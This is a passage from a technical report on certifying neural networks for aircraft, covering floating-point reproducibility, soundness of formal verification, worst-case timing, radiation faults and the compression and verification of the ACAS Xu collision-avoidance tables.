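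How often this happens depends on how many inputs lie near a boundary. Suppose a runway finder reports a runway when its confidence exceeds 0.5, and its confidence is spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55 for 1 per cent of images. If the avionics computer's confidence differs from the workstation's by 10⁻⁷, the two will give different answers on one image in 100 million, or about once every 2,800 hours at ten images a second. If quantisation makes the difference 0.01, they will give different answers on one image in 1,000, or 36 times an hour.

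Isolated disagreements like these matter more if one decision has lasting effects, such as advice to climb rather than descend, or if the network uses its own earlier outputs as inputs. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* (2021), an engineering article about running networks on Android devices, warns that errors can accumulate when a network runs for many iterations.

### Measured differences between computers

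Schlögl and colleagues ran fixed image-recognition networks on 75 hardware configurations, 64 with ordinary processors and 11 with graphics processors, using the same software version throughout. For a single network and input, the configurations produced up to 26 different sets of output scores.

Each ordinary processor always repeated its own results, but across the processors there were between 3 and 16 different outputs, depending on the network. The researchers traced most of the differences to the width of the registers and the number of cores. With more cores, each core's share of the work can become too small to fill the wide registers, which changes the order of the additions. An avionics developer could therefore change the network's output by giving it two more cores on the same type of processor.

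Graphics processors were less predictable, and 39 of their 99 outputs varied between runs on the same device. The software could calculate a convolution in several ways and timed them at the start of each session to find the fastest. Small variations in the timing led it to choose different methods. On one device, 33 runs used six different sequences of methods and produced four different outputs.

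These differences rarely changed the label the network assigned to natural images, so they hardly affected its accuracy score. The software dates from 2021. An avionics developer would normally fix the processor, the number of cores and the calculation method in advance, which would remove the main causes of variation in flight but not on the workstation, which typically uses the kind of graphics processor whose output varied in the study. The developer may therefore have no single correct output to compare with the avionics computer's.

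### Proofs that do not cover the deployed network

Tests cover only some inputs. Formal verification uses a program called a verifier to prove a property for every input in a stated set. For example, a verifier may prove that a network recognises the same digit in an image if the brightness of each pixel changes by no more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many verifiers analyse the network as if the computer used exact arithmetic.

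Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether such proofs hold when the network runs on a real computer. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on small colour photographs, and for each network picked 32 images that a verifier had certified as safe. They adjusted the brightness of each image until the verifier could only just prove it safe, then searched the supposedly safe range for a counterexample. They repeated the search for five ways of calculating a convolution and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases.

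| Way of calculating the convolution | Counterexamples for 32 digits | Counterexamples for 32 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method is faster but less precise, which fits its higher count. The researchers looked for images at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so 82 in 320 is not an estimate of how often ordinary inputs would cause trouble. However, *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also reports counterexamples within the proven range of unaltered test images.

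Jia and Rinard reject the remedy of proving the property for a range of 0.1 and then claiming it only for 0.09999, because nobody has shown that the numerical errors of the verifier and the network fit inside such a margin. They recommend that a verifier's developers state which implementations its proofs apply to.

Some verifiers account for rounding by adjusting their bounds outward, so that the bounds always contain the exact mathematical result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that this may not be enough. The computer on board produces a rounded result that depends on its number format and the order of its operations, and this result can lie outside the bounds. Running the verifier in higher precision would not help, since its bounds would still be built around the exact result.

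To demonstrate the gap, the researchers altered a digit-recognition network so that it behaved normally in some computing environments and wrongly in others. One version classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly with 64-bit numbers and 0.11 per cent with 32-bit numbers. They then ran verifiers in ten set-ups on five such networks, using 100 images. None of the ten set-ups detected the sensitivity to number format. All ten detected the easiest case of sensitivity to the order of additions, four detected a harder one and none detected the hardest.

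The hardest case never misbehaved in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, so that failure is possible but was not observed. An attacker who knew how the target computer calculates also made all the altered networks, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce a network that depends so strongly on rounding. The result matters most to developers who rely on a proof to accept a network from an outside supplier.

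Szász and colleagues also identify when a proof does apply. The computer must always perform the same operations in the same order, and the verifier must follow that order with the same number format and rounding rules. The verifier's limits then contain the computer's actual result. An avionics computer with a fixed program can meet this condition more easily than a cloud server. The developer still needs to know the exact order, and has to repeat the proof if a new compiler changes it. For a quantised network, the proof must cover the integer version, because verifiers designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantised ones.

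### Two ways to show equivalence

A developer can show that the inference model *M* matches the trained model *N* exactly, or that it differs by a limited amount and still meets its requirements. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, EASA's objective is that converting *N* to *M* must not degrade the model's behaviour.

Exact equivalence means that *M*(*x*) = *N*(*x*), bit for bit, for every input. Cima and colleagues treat this as the ideal. It makes checking simple, because any difference is an error, and every result obtained with the trained model also holds for the network on board. But a quantised network cannot exactly match its floating-point original, and if the workstation does not reproduce its own results, there is no single output to match.

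A developer can avoid both problems by converting the network first and then measuring its performance with a slow reference version of *M* on the workstation. The reference version performs the same arithmetic as the avionics computer, so the two should agree exactly. Exact agreement is easier to achieve with integers because the order of additions doesn't affect the total, provided it does not overflow. For 8-bit numbers, each product is at most 255 × 255 = 65,025, so a signed 32-bit total can hold the sum of about 33,000 of the largest products.

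Using integers does not guarantee agreement, though, because the computer usually has to rescale each total before it goes into the next layer. Suppose the total is 13 and the scaling factor is 0.5. The result is 6.5. One device may round this up to 7, and another may round it to the nearest even number, 6. The reference version must use the same rounding rule as the avionics computer.

Jia and Rinard describe another way to get exact results, even when the underlying calculation uses floating-point numbers. Make every input to a layer a multiple of *s*₀ and every weight a multiple of *s*₁. The correct sum of their products is then a multiple of *s*₀*s*₁. If the computer's error is always less than *E*, and

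*s*₀*s*₁ > 2*E*

then the computed sum is less than half a step from the correct one, and rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error completely. The price is coarser weights and inputs.

The alternative is to accept a difference and limit it. Let *eₖ* be the largest error after layer *k*. If a layer can amplify an incoming error by a factor of *L* and adds a new rounding error of at most *r*, then

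*eₖ* ≤ *L* · *eₖ*₋₁ + *r*

For ten layers with *L* = 2 and no error at the start, the limit is (2¹⁰ − 1)*r* = 1,023*r*. With 32-bit numbers, *r* might be 10⁻⁶, so the limit is about 0.001, which is good enough for many purposes. If a runway finder's position is within 2 pixels of the truth on the workstation and the conversion moves it by at most 0.001 pixels, it is within 2.001 pixels on board. With 8-bit numbers and *r* = 0.0039, the limit is about 4, which is useless for an output between −1 and 1. The real difference is probably far smaller, but this calculation cannot show that.

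For most quantised networks, developers therefore have to test again on the target by running the test set through the avionics computer and scoring the results directly against the requirements. At ten images a second, ten million images take 11.6 days. If quantisation corrects 40 errors and introduces 40 new ones, the average score stays the same, even if all the new errors involve distant runways. Developers should therefore also compare the original and quantised models image by image and look at where they disagree.

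Testing on the target hardware covers quantisation, compilation and the processor together, but only for the inputs in the test set. A proof about the trained model also does not carry over to the inference model. Exact agreement with a reference version is therefore the better basis where integer arithmetic makes it practical, though testing on the target is still necessary to check that the agreement holds there.

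### Unambiguous models and traceable code

Both methods require a precise description of what the network is supposed to compute. Many developers exchange networks in the ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format, which defines standard data types, operations and a way to connect them. A normative specification sets out what these mean, but an ONNX file does not determine every detail of how the network runs. According to a draft ONNX security document from 2026, a model that passes validation may still contain operations that do not follow the specification.

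A working group called SONNX, for Safe ONNX, is developing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-critical systems. Its members include Airbus, Thales and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. Jenn's 2026 conference talk, *SONNX*, set out the limits of ONNX for certification and the group's first results. The software company Critical Software, also a member, describes in *Dependable AI* two papers accepted for conferences in 2026. The first paper defines operations at two levels, one mathematical and one close to the code. It proves that the lower level correctly implements the higher one, then extracts code from the lower level, for example in C. The second paper does the same for the graph that connects the operations.

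The result is a verified reference implementation against which developers can test faster versions. It could also serve as the reference needed for exact equivalence if it specifies the rounding and the order of operations. The work is still at an early stage. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the code that accompanies the first paper, covers only some of the operations, while the goal of the wider project is a complete verified system for running networks.

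A precise description of a network is useful only if someone can follow it into the final program. In *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues point out that the common training frameworks rely on proprietary or opaque modules to put a network on its target hardware. AIDGE is an open-source alternative that generates source code from a network. Its developers want every step to give the same result when repeated, and every layer to keep the same identifier from the model to the source code. An engineer who finds a wrong value in the program could then trace it to a layer and the conversion step that produced it.

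The 2024 paper is a preliminary analysis of what AIDGE could contribute to certification, so it contains no example of a certified network. The French research project behind the platform is due to run until 2027.

According to Perotto and colleagues, the tracing must reach the source code at design assurance Levels B and C and the executable program at Level A. Readable source code is therefore not enough for the most critical functions. For instance, Cima and colleagues note that on NVIDIA graphics processors, proprietary software translates documented intermediate instructions into the ones the chip executes. A developer can trace the network to the intermediate instructions but cannot inspect the final translation.

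## Timing, memory and hardware faults on the avionics computer

Correct outputs must also arrive on time. To fit a network into its time slot on the avionics computer, engineers need to know its worst-case execution time, the longest it can take to run on that computer.

The longest time a program can take to run is hard to establish if it repeats a loop until its answer is good enough, or takes a longer path for some inputs. A feedforward network, in which numbers only pass forward from layer to layer, performs the same multiplications and additions whatever image or measurement it receives.

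Take a network with 5 inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and 5 outputs. The number of multiplications is

5 × 50 + 5 × (50 × 50) + 50 × 5 = 13,000

A processor that performs 100 million multiply-and-add operations a second needs 0.13 milliseconds to run the network once. The weights take up 52 kilobytes at 4 bytes each, and the program has to store the outputs of only two layers at a time.

The running time of the software around the network may vary more. For example, merging overlapping detections takes longer if the network outputs 500 candidate runways than if it outputs five, so engineers have to cap the number of candidates.

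### Waiting for memory

The figure of 0.13 milliseconds excludes any time the processor spends waiting for weights. The weights are stored in main memory, which is slow, and the processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast cache. A 32-kilobyte cache cannot hold all 52 kilobytes of weights, so the processor has to fetch some of them from main memory again every time the network runs.

Suppose each fetch takes 100 nanoseconds and brings in 16 neighbouring weights. Loading all the weights then takes about 813 fetches, or 0.08 milliseconds, which raises the total to 0.21 milliseconds. But if engineers cannot prove which weights will be in the cache, they have to allow for a separate fetch for each weight. That adds 1.3 milliseconds instead of 0.08, making the estimate eleven times the original.

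*Time-predictable Deep Noise Suppression on an Edge Device* (Cerioli, Strøm and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a network that removes noise from speech. The network ran on Patmos, a processor designed for predictable timing, at 80 million cycles a second. A static analysis tool, which calculates an upper limit on running time from the program and a model of the processor, gave 64.4 million cycles, while the measured time was 28.6 million. The tool could not guarantee that any data would be in the cache, and waiting for data made up 57 per cent of its upper limit.

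If the tool's model of the processor is correct, the true worst-case time lies between the measured 0.36 seconds and the tool's bound of 0.8 seconds. Reserving 0.8 seconds is then safe but may leave more than half the slot unused, while 0.36 seconds may be too short.

The same experiment shows how much the number format can affect speed. An earlier version of the program used floating-point scaling factors and took 12.1 billion cycles in an emulator. Switching to fixed-point numbers and lookup tables made it about 420 times faster. The network, with roughly three million weights, did not fit in the board's default two megabytes of memory, so the researchers had to use separate memory chips. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) gives another reason to avoid floating-point arithmetic, since its execution time is difficult to predict.

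### Code written for timing analysis

Engineers can also generate the network's program in a form suited to timing analysis. *ACETONE* (De Albuquerque Silva, Carle and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool from ONERA, Airbus and the University of Toulouse that turns a trained feedforward network into C code. Another tool, OTAWA, can then calculate a bound on the code's execution time.

The first version handled convolutions inefficiently. In a talk the following year, *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems*, De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues (2023) reported two improvements. Rewriting convolutions as matrix multiplications halved the average measured time. The time fell by 98 per cent when they used instructions that process several numbers at once and split the matrices into blocks to suit the cache. Formulas for choosing the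 block sizes reduced cache misses by up to 60 per cent. The project used an ARM Cortex-A15 processor, and its test networks included a digit reader and a collision-avoidance network.

The researchers got this speed without compiler optimisations. That matters for certification because such optimisations can make it hard to trace the final program back to its source code, as Lesage, Boniol and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures*.

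A developer who needs still more speed can divide the work between cores, the separate processing units on one chip. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, did this with an image network modelled on GoogLeNet, whose later layers form parallel branches. Their software assigns each layer in advance to one of four Cortex-A15 cores, which exchange results through shared memory.

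| Cycles per image | One core | Four cores | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated bound, whole network | 29.0 billion | 26.8 billion | 8% |
| Calculated bound, branching part | 4.81 billion | 2.60 billion | 46% |
| Measured, whole network | 2.42 billion | 2.22 billion | 8% |
| Measured, branching part | 0.27 billion | 0.19 billion | 31% |

The overall saving is small because two early convolutions, which the schedule does not split, account for 83 per cent of the single-core bound. Even if everything else took no time, the saving could not exceed 17 per cent. The four cores would need 2.2 seconds per image at an assumed one billion cycles a second, which is far too slow for a runway finder that receives ten images a second.

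The calculated and measured rows come from different chips. OTAWA does not support the internal design of the Cortex-A15, so the researchers calculated the worst-case bound for another ARM chip. The savings can be compared fairly, but the experiment gives no such bound for the computer that ran the network.

The measurements show interference between cores. Loading the input took 0.98 million cycles on one core and 3.34 million when all four cores loaded it at once, which is close to the fourfold increase expected if the memory served the cores in turn. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues do not study this interference, but add a margin to every layer to cover it. A developer would have to justify the size of that margin, and a handful of measurements would not be enough. Even on a single core, one layer took about a million cycles in one run out of ten and half as many in the other nine.

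### Choosing a processor

EASA guidance covers multicore processors in AMC 20-193 and airborne electronic hardware in general in AMC 20-152A, which supplements DO-254. The FAA has counterparts to both documents. Lesage and colleagues examined how this guidance would apply to computers that run neural networks.

The simplest option is a processor with a single active core, which avoids interference between cores and falls outside AMC 20-193, but is slower. AMC 20-152A still applies. For an off-the-shelf chip, the developer has to identify the functions the aircraft uses, stay within the manufacturer's limits, and prevent unused functions, including disabled cores, from switching on by accident.

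When a processor has several active cores, the developer has to find every interference channel, such as a shared cache or memory controller, and show that the programs' combined demand never exceeds what the hardware can supply. If the developer can keep the programs from interfering with one another, they can verify each one separately. Otherwise they have to verify all the programs running together on the target hardware in their final configuration. An update to the weather display might then require new tests of a network that had already met its deadline.

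Graphics processors (GPUs) suit neural networks because they perform many identical calculations at once, but their scheduling is hard to analyse. Lesage and colleagues use the NVIDIA Jetson AGX Xavier as an example. Its GPU has 512 cores in eight groups, and an internal scheduler assigns work to the groups during execution. On most commercial GPUs, outsiders can only guess at the scheduler's rules. If two programs share the GPU, a network that needs 0.13 milliseconds to run might have to wait 5 milliseconds for a display program to finish.

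Keeping the programs on separate groups of cores would help, but on this GPU it relies on undocumented features, and the guidance requires developers to follow the manufacturer's specification. Lesage and colleagues suggest letting only one program use the GPU at a time, which simplifies the analysis but reduces performance. The GPU and the ordinary processor would still compete for the main memory they share.

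Dedicated accelerators are chips, or parts of chips, built for the operations of neural networks. The difficulty of approving them depends mainly on how much the developer can find out about them. The manual for NXP's i.MX 8M Plus gives little detail about the accelerator's internal design, and the software that drives the accelerator may send unsupported operations back to the main processor, even if the developer budgeted time for them on the accelerator. NVIDIA's NVDLA has an open design that engineers can inspect, but its timing still depends on whether it has its own memory or shares the main memory.

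An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the developer can configure. *Efficient and Mathematically Robust Operations for Certified Neural Networks Inference* (2024) calls such a design a "white box" and considers this a clear advantage for certification. But the developer then has to assure a custom hardware design as well as the software. The configured circuit may also compete with the processor for memory.

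Supporting tools can also be an obstacle. The original compiler for the VTA, an open FPGA accelerator, did not fit the DO-178C approach, so Faure-Gignoux's team wrote a separate one (*Compilation and Execution of an Embeddable YOLO-NAS on the VTA*, 2026).

Mobility Engineering's *The Future of Avionics* presents a reference design from Intel and Daedalean that pairs an 11th-generation Core i7 processor with an Agilex FPGA. The vendors claim that the design meets all the requirements for future certifiable systems with machine learning, and that Intel's documentation package supports DO-254 approval up to Level A. The article gives no execution times or test results to support these claims.

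The article says more about the problem the companies hope to solve. It reports that manufacturers may withhold details of how a shared cache works, and that certification can require developers to disable up to three cores of a four-core processor. Intel's documents might supply some of the missing information about the cache, but the developer would still have to show that a particular network meets its deadline on the finished computer.

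### When radiation changes a bit

Cosmic rays produce neutrons in the atmosphere, and these neutrons are far more common at cruising altitude than on the ground. A neutron that strikes a chip can flip a stored bit without permanently damaging the hardware.

The effect on a weight depends on which bit flips. A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. For 0.5, the exponent bits are 01111110, or 126, and the value is 2¹²⁶⁻¹²⁷ = 2⁻¹. If the top exponent bit flips, they become 11111110, or 254, and the weight is

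2²⁵⁴⁻¹²⁷ = 2¹²⁷ ≈ 1.7 × 10³⁸

This weight will dominate its neuron's sum unless the input it multiplies is zero or extremely small. Flipping the last fraction bit would change 0.5 to 0.50000006, which hardly ever matters.

Quantised weights limit the error that a flipped bit can cause. In the earlier 8-bit example, 0.3 was stored as 166. Flipping the top bit changes this to 38, which represents −0.71. The error is large, but the new value is still within the normal range for a weight.

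### Networks in particle beams

Engineers can test how a chip responds to radiation faults by flipping bits in a simulation of it or by putting the real chip in a particle beam. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) used a proton beam on a commercial board that combines a processor and an FPGA. The board ran a small image classifier under Linux, without any protection against radiation, and classified ten test images repeatedly in blocks of 100. The study concerned spacecraft, but an aircraft computer built from similar parts could fail in similar ways.

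The program stopped seven times. Restarting the process was enough in two cases, four needed a reboot or reset, and one ended with a power cycle. On two other occasions, it kept running but gave wrong answers.

In the longer of these episodes, the network made 61 correct classifications and then output "bird" 39 times in a row, although none of the ten images showed a bird. It still produced an output every 23 to 24 milliseconds. The process was still running, the system log showed no related error, the memory test before the block had passed, and the power readings were in their usual range. The recorded episode ended only because the researchers had scheduled an FPGA reload at that point, so nobody knows how long it would have lasted.

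A watchdog that checks only whether a program is still running would not have detected this long run of errors, which is the dangerous kind for a runway finder.

All nine events happened while a wide beam covered the processor, the memory chip and part of the board. The researchers do not attribute the events to the memory chip, because they used the wide beam later in the campaign, when the board had already absorbed more radiation. Under the wide beam, one interruption occurred for about every 2.8 billion protons per square centimetre, and one episode of wrong answers for every 6 billion.

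If the computer were exposed in flight to 6,000 particles per square centimetre per hour, and each did as much harm as one of these protons, there would be an interruption roughly every 460,000 hours and an episode of wrong answers roughly every million hours. The latter rate, 10⁻⁶ per hour, would be acceptable for a major failure condition but ten times too high for a hazardous one. This estimate is very uncertain. Only two episodes were observed, so the 95 per cent interval around their rate spans a factor of about 30, and neutrons at altitude differ from the protons in this beam.

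*Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) reports a neutron-beam test of a digit-recognition network whose neurons exchange brief pulses. The network ran on an FPGA, with three copies of some parts of the design. Accuracy stayed at about 82 per cent in runs of around 20 minutes, but dropped abruptly in two of six runs lasting about four hours. The network kept learning during the long runs, whereas an avionics network with frozen weights would not. The researchers suspect faults other than the flipped weights they simulated, so fault injection may miss failures that a beam test reveals.

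### Protections and their costs

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each word. A common scheme adds 8 bits to every 64, which takes 12.5 per cent more memory, and it can correct one flipped bit and detect two. Suppose each bit has a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of flipping in an hour. The 416,000 bits of the small network's weights then suffer a flip about 4 × 10⁻⁵ times an hour. With error correction, two bits have to flip in the same 72-bit word before the computer repairs the first. If it repairs all 6,500 words once an hour, the rate of double flips is about

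6,500 × (72 × 71 / 2) × (10⁻¹⁰)² ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹³ per hour

This assumes that bits flip independently and that wrong bits are corrected in storage. However, one particle can sometimes flip two neighbouring bits. In the on-chip memory of the board that Memon and colleagues tested, error correction fixes the value that the processor reads but leaves the wrong bit in storage, so a second flip could add to the error. The board's main memory had no error correction because its single memory chip could not provide it. Protecting the memory also does not help with faults in the circuits that do the arithmetic.

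Range checks take little computation and catch the most extreme errors. Since the weights are frozen, the computer can reject any weight outside the range the developer recorded, and it can check each neuron's output in the same way. The small network has 305 neurons after the input layer, so checking an upper and a lower limit for each output takes 610 comparisons, compared with the network's 13,000 multiplications. These checks would catch a weight of 10³⁸, but they would miss a weight that had changed from 0.3 to −0.71 or an incorrect answer of "bird". A checksum over all the weights would catch the changed weight, but the computer has to read every weight to calculate it.

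Memon and colleagues recommend checking the network's answers. One way would be to run the network once a second on a stored image whose correct answer is known. For a runway finder that processes ten images a second, this would add 10 per cent to the computation, and it would probably reveal within about a second that the network was stuck on one answer. It would not catch a fault that affects only some images, or one that disappears before the next check.

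Redundancy gives broader protection. Three copies of the network can run with a majority vote, so that two working copies outvote a faulty one. This takes roughly three times the hardware and power, or three times the computing time if one processor runs all the copies in turn. Random bit flips rarely affect two copies in the same way, but identical copies share any design mistake, so voting can't correct it. Voting is simplest if working copies produce exactly the same output, bit for bit.

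Two copies cost less and can reveal a disagreement, but not which copy is wrong. Some processors run the same program on the same inputs on two cores in lockstep and compare the results. AMC 20-193 does not count such a pair as a multicore processor.

Developers can also protect only the circuits where faults do the most harm. In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025), Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues injected faults into a detailed simulation of an accelerator and used the results to decide where protection was worth the extra chip area and power. AMC 20-152A excludes radiation effects, as Lesage and colleagues note, so developers have to justify these decisions elsewhere in the safety assessment.

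If the finished computer matches the reference outputs, meets its deadline with all the other programs running and recovers from injected faults, the developer has good evidence that the network is implemented correctly, at least under the conditions tested. These tests don't show whether what the network learned in simulation carries over to real flight.

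## Networks that copy a table or an existing algorithm

Surrogate networks are the easiest kind to check, because the table or algorithm they copy supplies the right answers. When a network copies a table, the developer can use the whole table for both training and testing, because the network is meant to memorise its training data, which would be a fault in most networks.

The best-known example is ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems intended to succeed TCAS, the system that large airliners carry today. ACAS Xa, for aircraft with pilots on board, issues instructions to climb or descend. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also issue instructions to turn, and researchers have tried hardest to compress the table for those turns.

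### From a decision model to a table

Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe how the table comes about. The designers model an encounter as a Markov decision process. At each step the two aircraft are in some state *s*, the system chooses an action *a*, and chance determines the next state *s*′ with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*. The designers attach a very high cost to a collision and a low cost to a disruptive alert. In its standard form, the score of an action is then

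*Q*(*s*, *a*) = −cost(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

which is the immediate cost, counted as negative, plus the expected score of acting as well as possible afterwards. A method called dynamic programming solves this equation for all states, and the best advice in each state is the action with the highest score.

Suppose a collision costs 10,000 points and a turn costs 10. In one state, the model gives a 0.05 per cent chance of collision if the aircraft flies straight on and none if it turns. Flying on scores −5 and turning scores −10, so the table advises flying on. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

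ACAS Xu uses seven quantities to describe the state: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The possible actions are "clear of conflict", which means do nothing, and a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

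The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. The designers cut the number of states by a factor of 180, mostly where the scores change smoothly, which left 120 million. With five scores per state and four bytes per score, the smaller table still takes up 2.4 gigabytes. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues estimate that an aircraft would need at least 4 gigabytes of memory to run the system. The latest versions of one GE Aerospace flight management computer have 512 megabytes. Certifying new hardware is slow and expensive, so Julian and colleagues aimed for less than 120 megabytes, to suit older computers.

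Keeping only the best advice for each state would save a lot of memory, but ACAS Xu needs the scores as well. Its sensors can't determine the state exactly, so it averages the scores over several possible states before choosing its advice. It also combines scores when there is more than one intruder.

### Forty-five small networks

Julian and colleagues tried simpler kinds of compression first. A linear formula was useless because its typical error was about as large as the spread of the scores. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes gave the wrong advice in more than 6 per cent of states. A neural network represented the table accurately in 2.4 megabytes.

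The loss function strongly affected how often the network chose the same action as the table. Ordinary training minimises the squared error of the scores, but the two best actions often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can reverse their order. A network trained this way preserved only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turn advisories. Adding a penalty for underestimating the best action or overestimating any other raised the figure to 90 to 94 per cent.

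Forty-five small networks replaced a single large one because the large one took longer to run than looking up the table. There is one small network for each combination of nine values of the time to lost separation and five previous advisories. Each has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, like the network in the earlier timing example. Each also has 13,305 weights and biases, stored in four bytes apiece, so all 45 networks fit into 2.4 megabytes.

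In millions of simulated encounters, the compressed system did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency and slightly worse on one operational measure. Julian and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's smoothness, which removes artefacts between the table's grid points. A disagreement with the table is therefore not always a mistake. But a developer who wants credit for an improvement has to show that the new advice is safer, and cannot do so by comparing it with the table's advice.

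### What the Reluplex proofs covered

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues set out to prove properties of the 45 networks for whole ranges of inputs. Each hidden neuron passes on a positive number unchanged ("on") or turns a negative one into zero ("off"). For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and the standard simplex algorithm can determine whether any input satisfies them. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one.

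The program, Reluplex, searches for an input that breaks the property. It lets neurons break the on-off rule temporarily, then repairs them. If a neuron still breaks the rule after five repairs, the program splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case. Often it had to split on only about a tenth of the neurons. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input breaks the property, so the property holds.

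| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | Held for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | Held for all |
| Six properties of single networks, such as "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left | 1 for each | Four held, one failed, one had no answer in time |

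The 35 failures were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. The single failure in the last row was a real fault. When the previous advice was "weak left" and the vertical separation was large, the network was supposed to repeat that advice or give the all-clear. Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither and its output differed from the table it was meant to copy. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

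These proofs improved on testing, but they cover only ten chosen properties, most of them in limited regions, and don't show that the networks agree with the table everywhere. Reluplex also uses floating-point arithmetic without a guarantee against rounding errors, and a proved property may not hold under the deployed computer's arithmetic. Computing time also grows quickly, and the 41 successful proofs in the first row took more than four and a half days.

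### A store of corrected answers

A safety net gets full agreement without proving anything about the network in general. In the version that Christensen and colleagues built, the developer runs the network *N* on every grid point *x* of the table *T*. Wherever the two give different advice, the developer saves *x* and the table's answer in a store *S*. In flight, the computer rounds the measured state to the nearest grid point and looks in the store first. If the point is there, the computer returns the saved answer, and otherwise it runs the network:

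*h*(*x*) = *T*(*x*) if *x* is in *S*, and *N*(*x*) otherwise

The combined system *h* matches the table at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is. A less accurate network increases memory use, and a useless one would fill the store with most of the table.

This guarantee depends on the implementation link. If the developer fills the store on a workstation and the avionics computer rounds differently, the network's choice between two closely scored actions could change at a point that is missing from the store. The safest course is to repeat the comparison on the avionics computer. The two systems in the study have 38.6 million grid points combined, so even at a millisecond per point this would take less than 11 hours.

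Christensen and colleagues used HCAS and VCAS, open-source systems modelled on early prototypes of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. HCAS advises turns and fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. VCAS advises climbs and descents. They compared networks with two to seven hidden layers of 25 to 200 neurons and found that three to five layers of about 50 to 100 worked best. They also trained the networks to pick the right advice instead of reproducing all the scores. This typically cut the share of inputs in the store by a factor of ten or more, especially for small networks.

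| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, with three hidden layers of 100 neurons | 9, with five hidden layers of 100 neurons |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average agreement before correction | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Both totals fit into 512 megabytes. The study reports a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS, compared with the 4 gigabytes for a full table.

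That comparison makes the method look better than it should, because HCAS and VCAS are much smaller than the systems they imitate. Since this safety net returns only advice, a plain list with one byte for each of HCAS's roughly 2.15 million grid points would do the same job in 2.15 megabytes, less than half the size of the safety net. For VCAS, the list would take 36.5 megabytes, about a sixth of the safety net's size. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would bring VCAS down to 20 megabytes, but the plain list would need only 18 with two answers packed into each byte.

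It is also unclear whether the savings carry over to the full system. Christensen and colleagues say that a production version would be considerably larger, and put the full range of ACAS Xu at roughly 1.2 billion states for each network. If each network were still wrong in 0.35 per cent of them, it would need 4.2 million stored answers. At 13 bytes each, the most compact format they propose for HCAS, these answers would take up 55 megabytes per network, or 2.2 gigabytes for 40 networks. A network that only picks advice would also have no proper scores to average when the state is uncertain.

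### Grid points and the space between them

An intruder is almost never exactly on a grid point. HCAS has grid points at 5,000 and 7,000 feet but none in between, and its angles are 9 degrees apart. The safety net therefore treats an intruder at 5,900 feet as if it were at 5,000. Rounding can also shift the intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees, or about 460 feet to the side at 5,900 feet. The advice is guaranteed to be correct for the rounded position, but not for the intruder's actual position.

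An earlier study, whose authors included Airbus engineers, checked continuous regions instead. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, divided the input space into boxes with table entries at their corners. A network *N* passes in a box *B* if

decisions of *N* anywhere in *B* ⊆ decisions of the table at the corners of *B*

In 87 per cent of the boxes the table has only one decision, so the network must give that decision throughout. In the others the network may switch between the table's decisions anywhere in the box. If a box fails, or the tools cannot prove that it passes, the computer uses the table's entries for that box in flight.

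The researchers first checked the boxes with DeepPoly, which calculates outer limits on a network's outputs. This took about 15 minutes and left some boxes undecided. Checking those with Reluplex and a similar tool, Planet, took another 48 to 63 hours, depending on the network.

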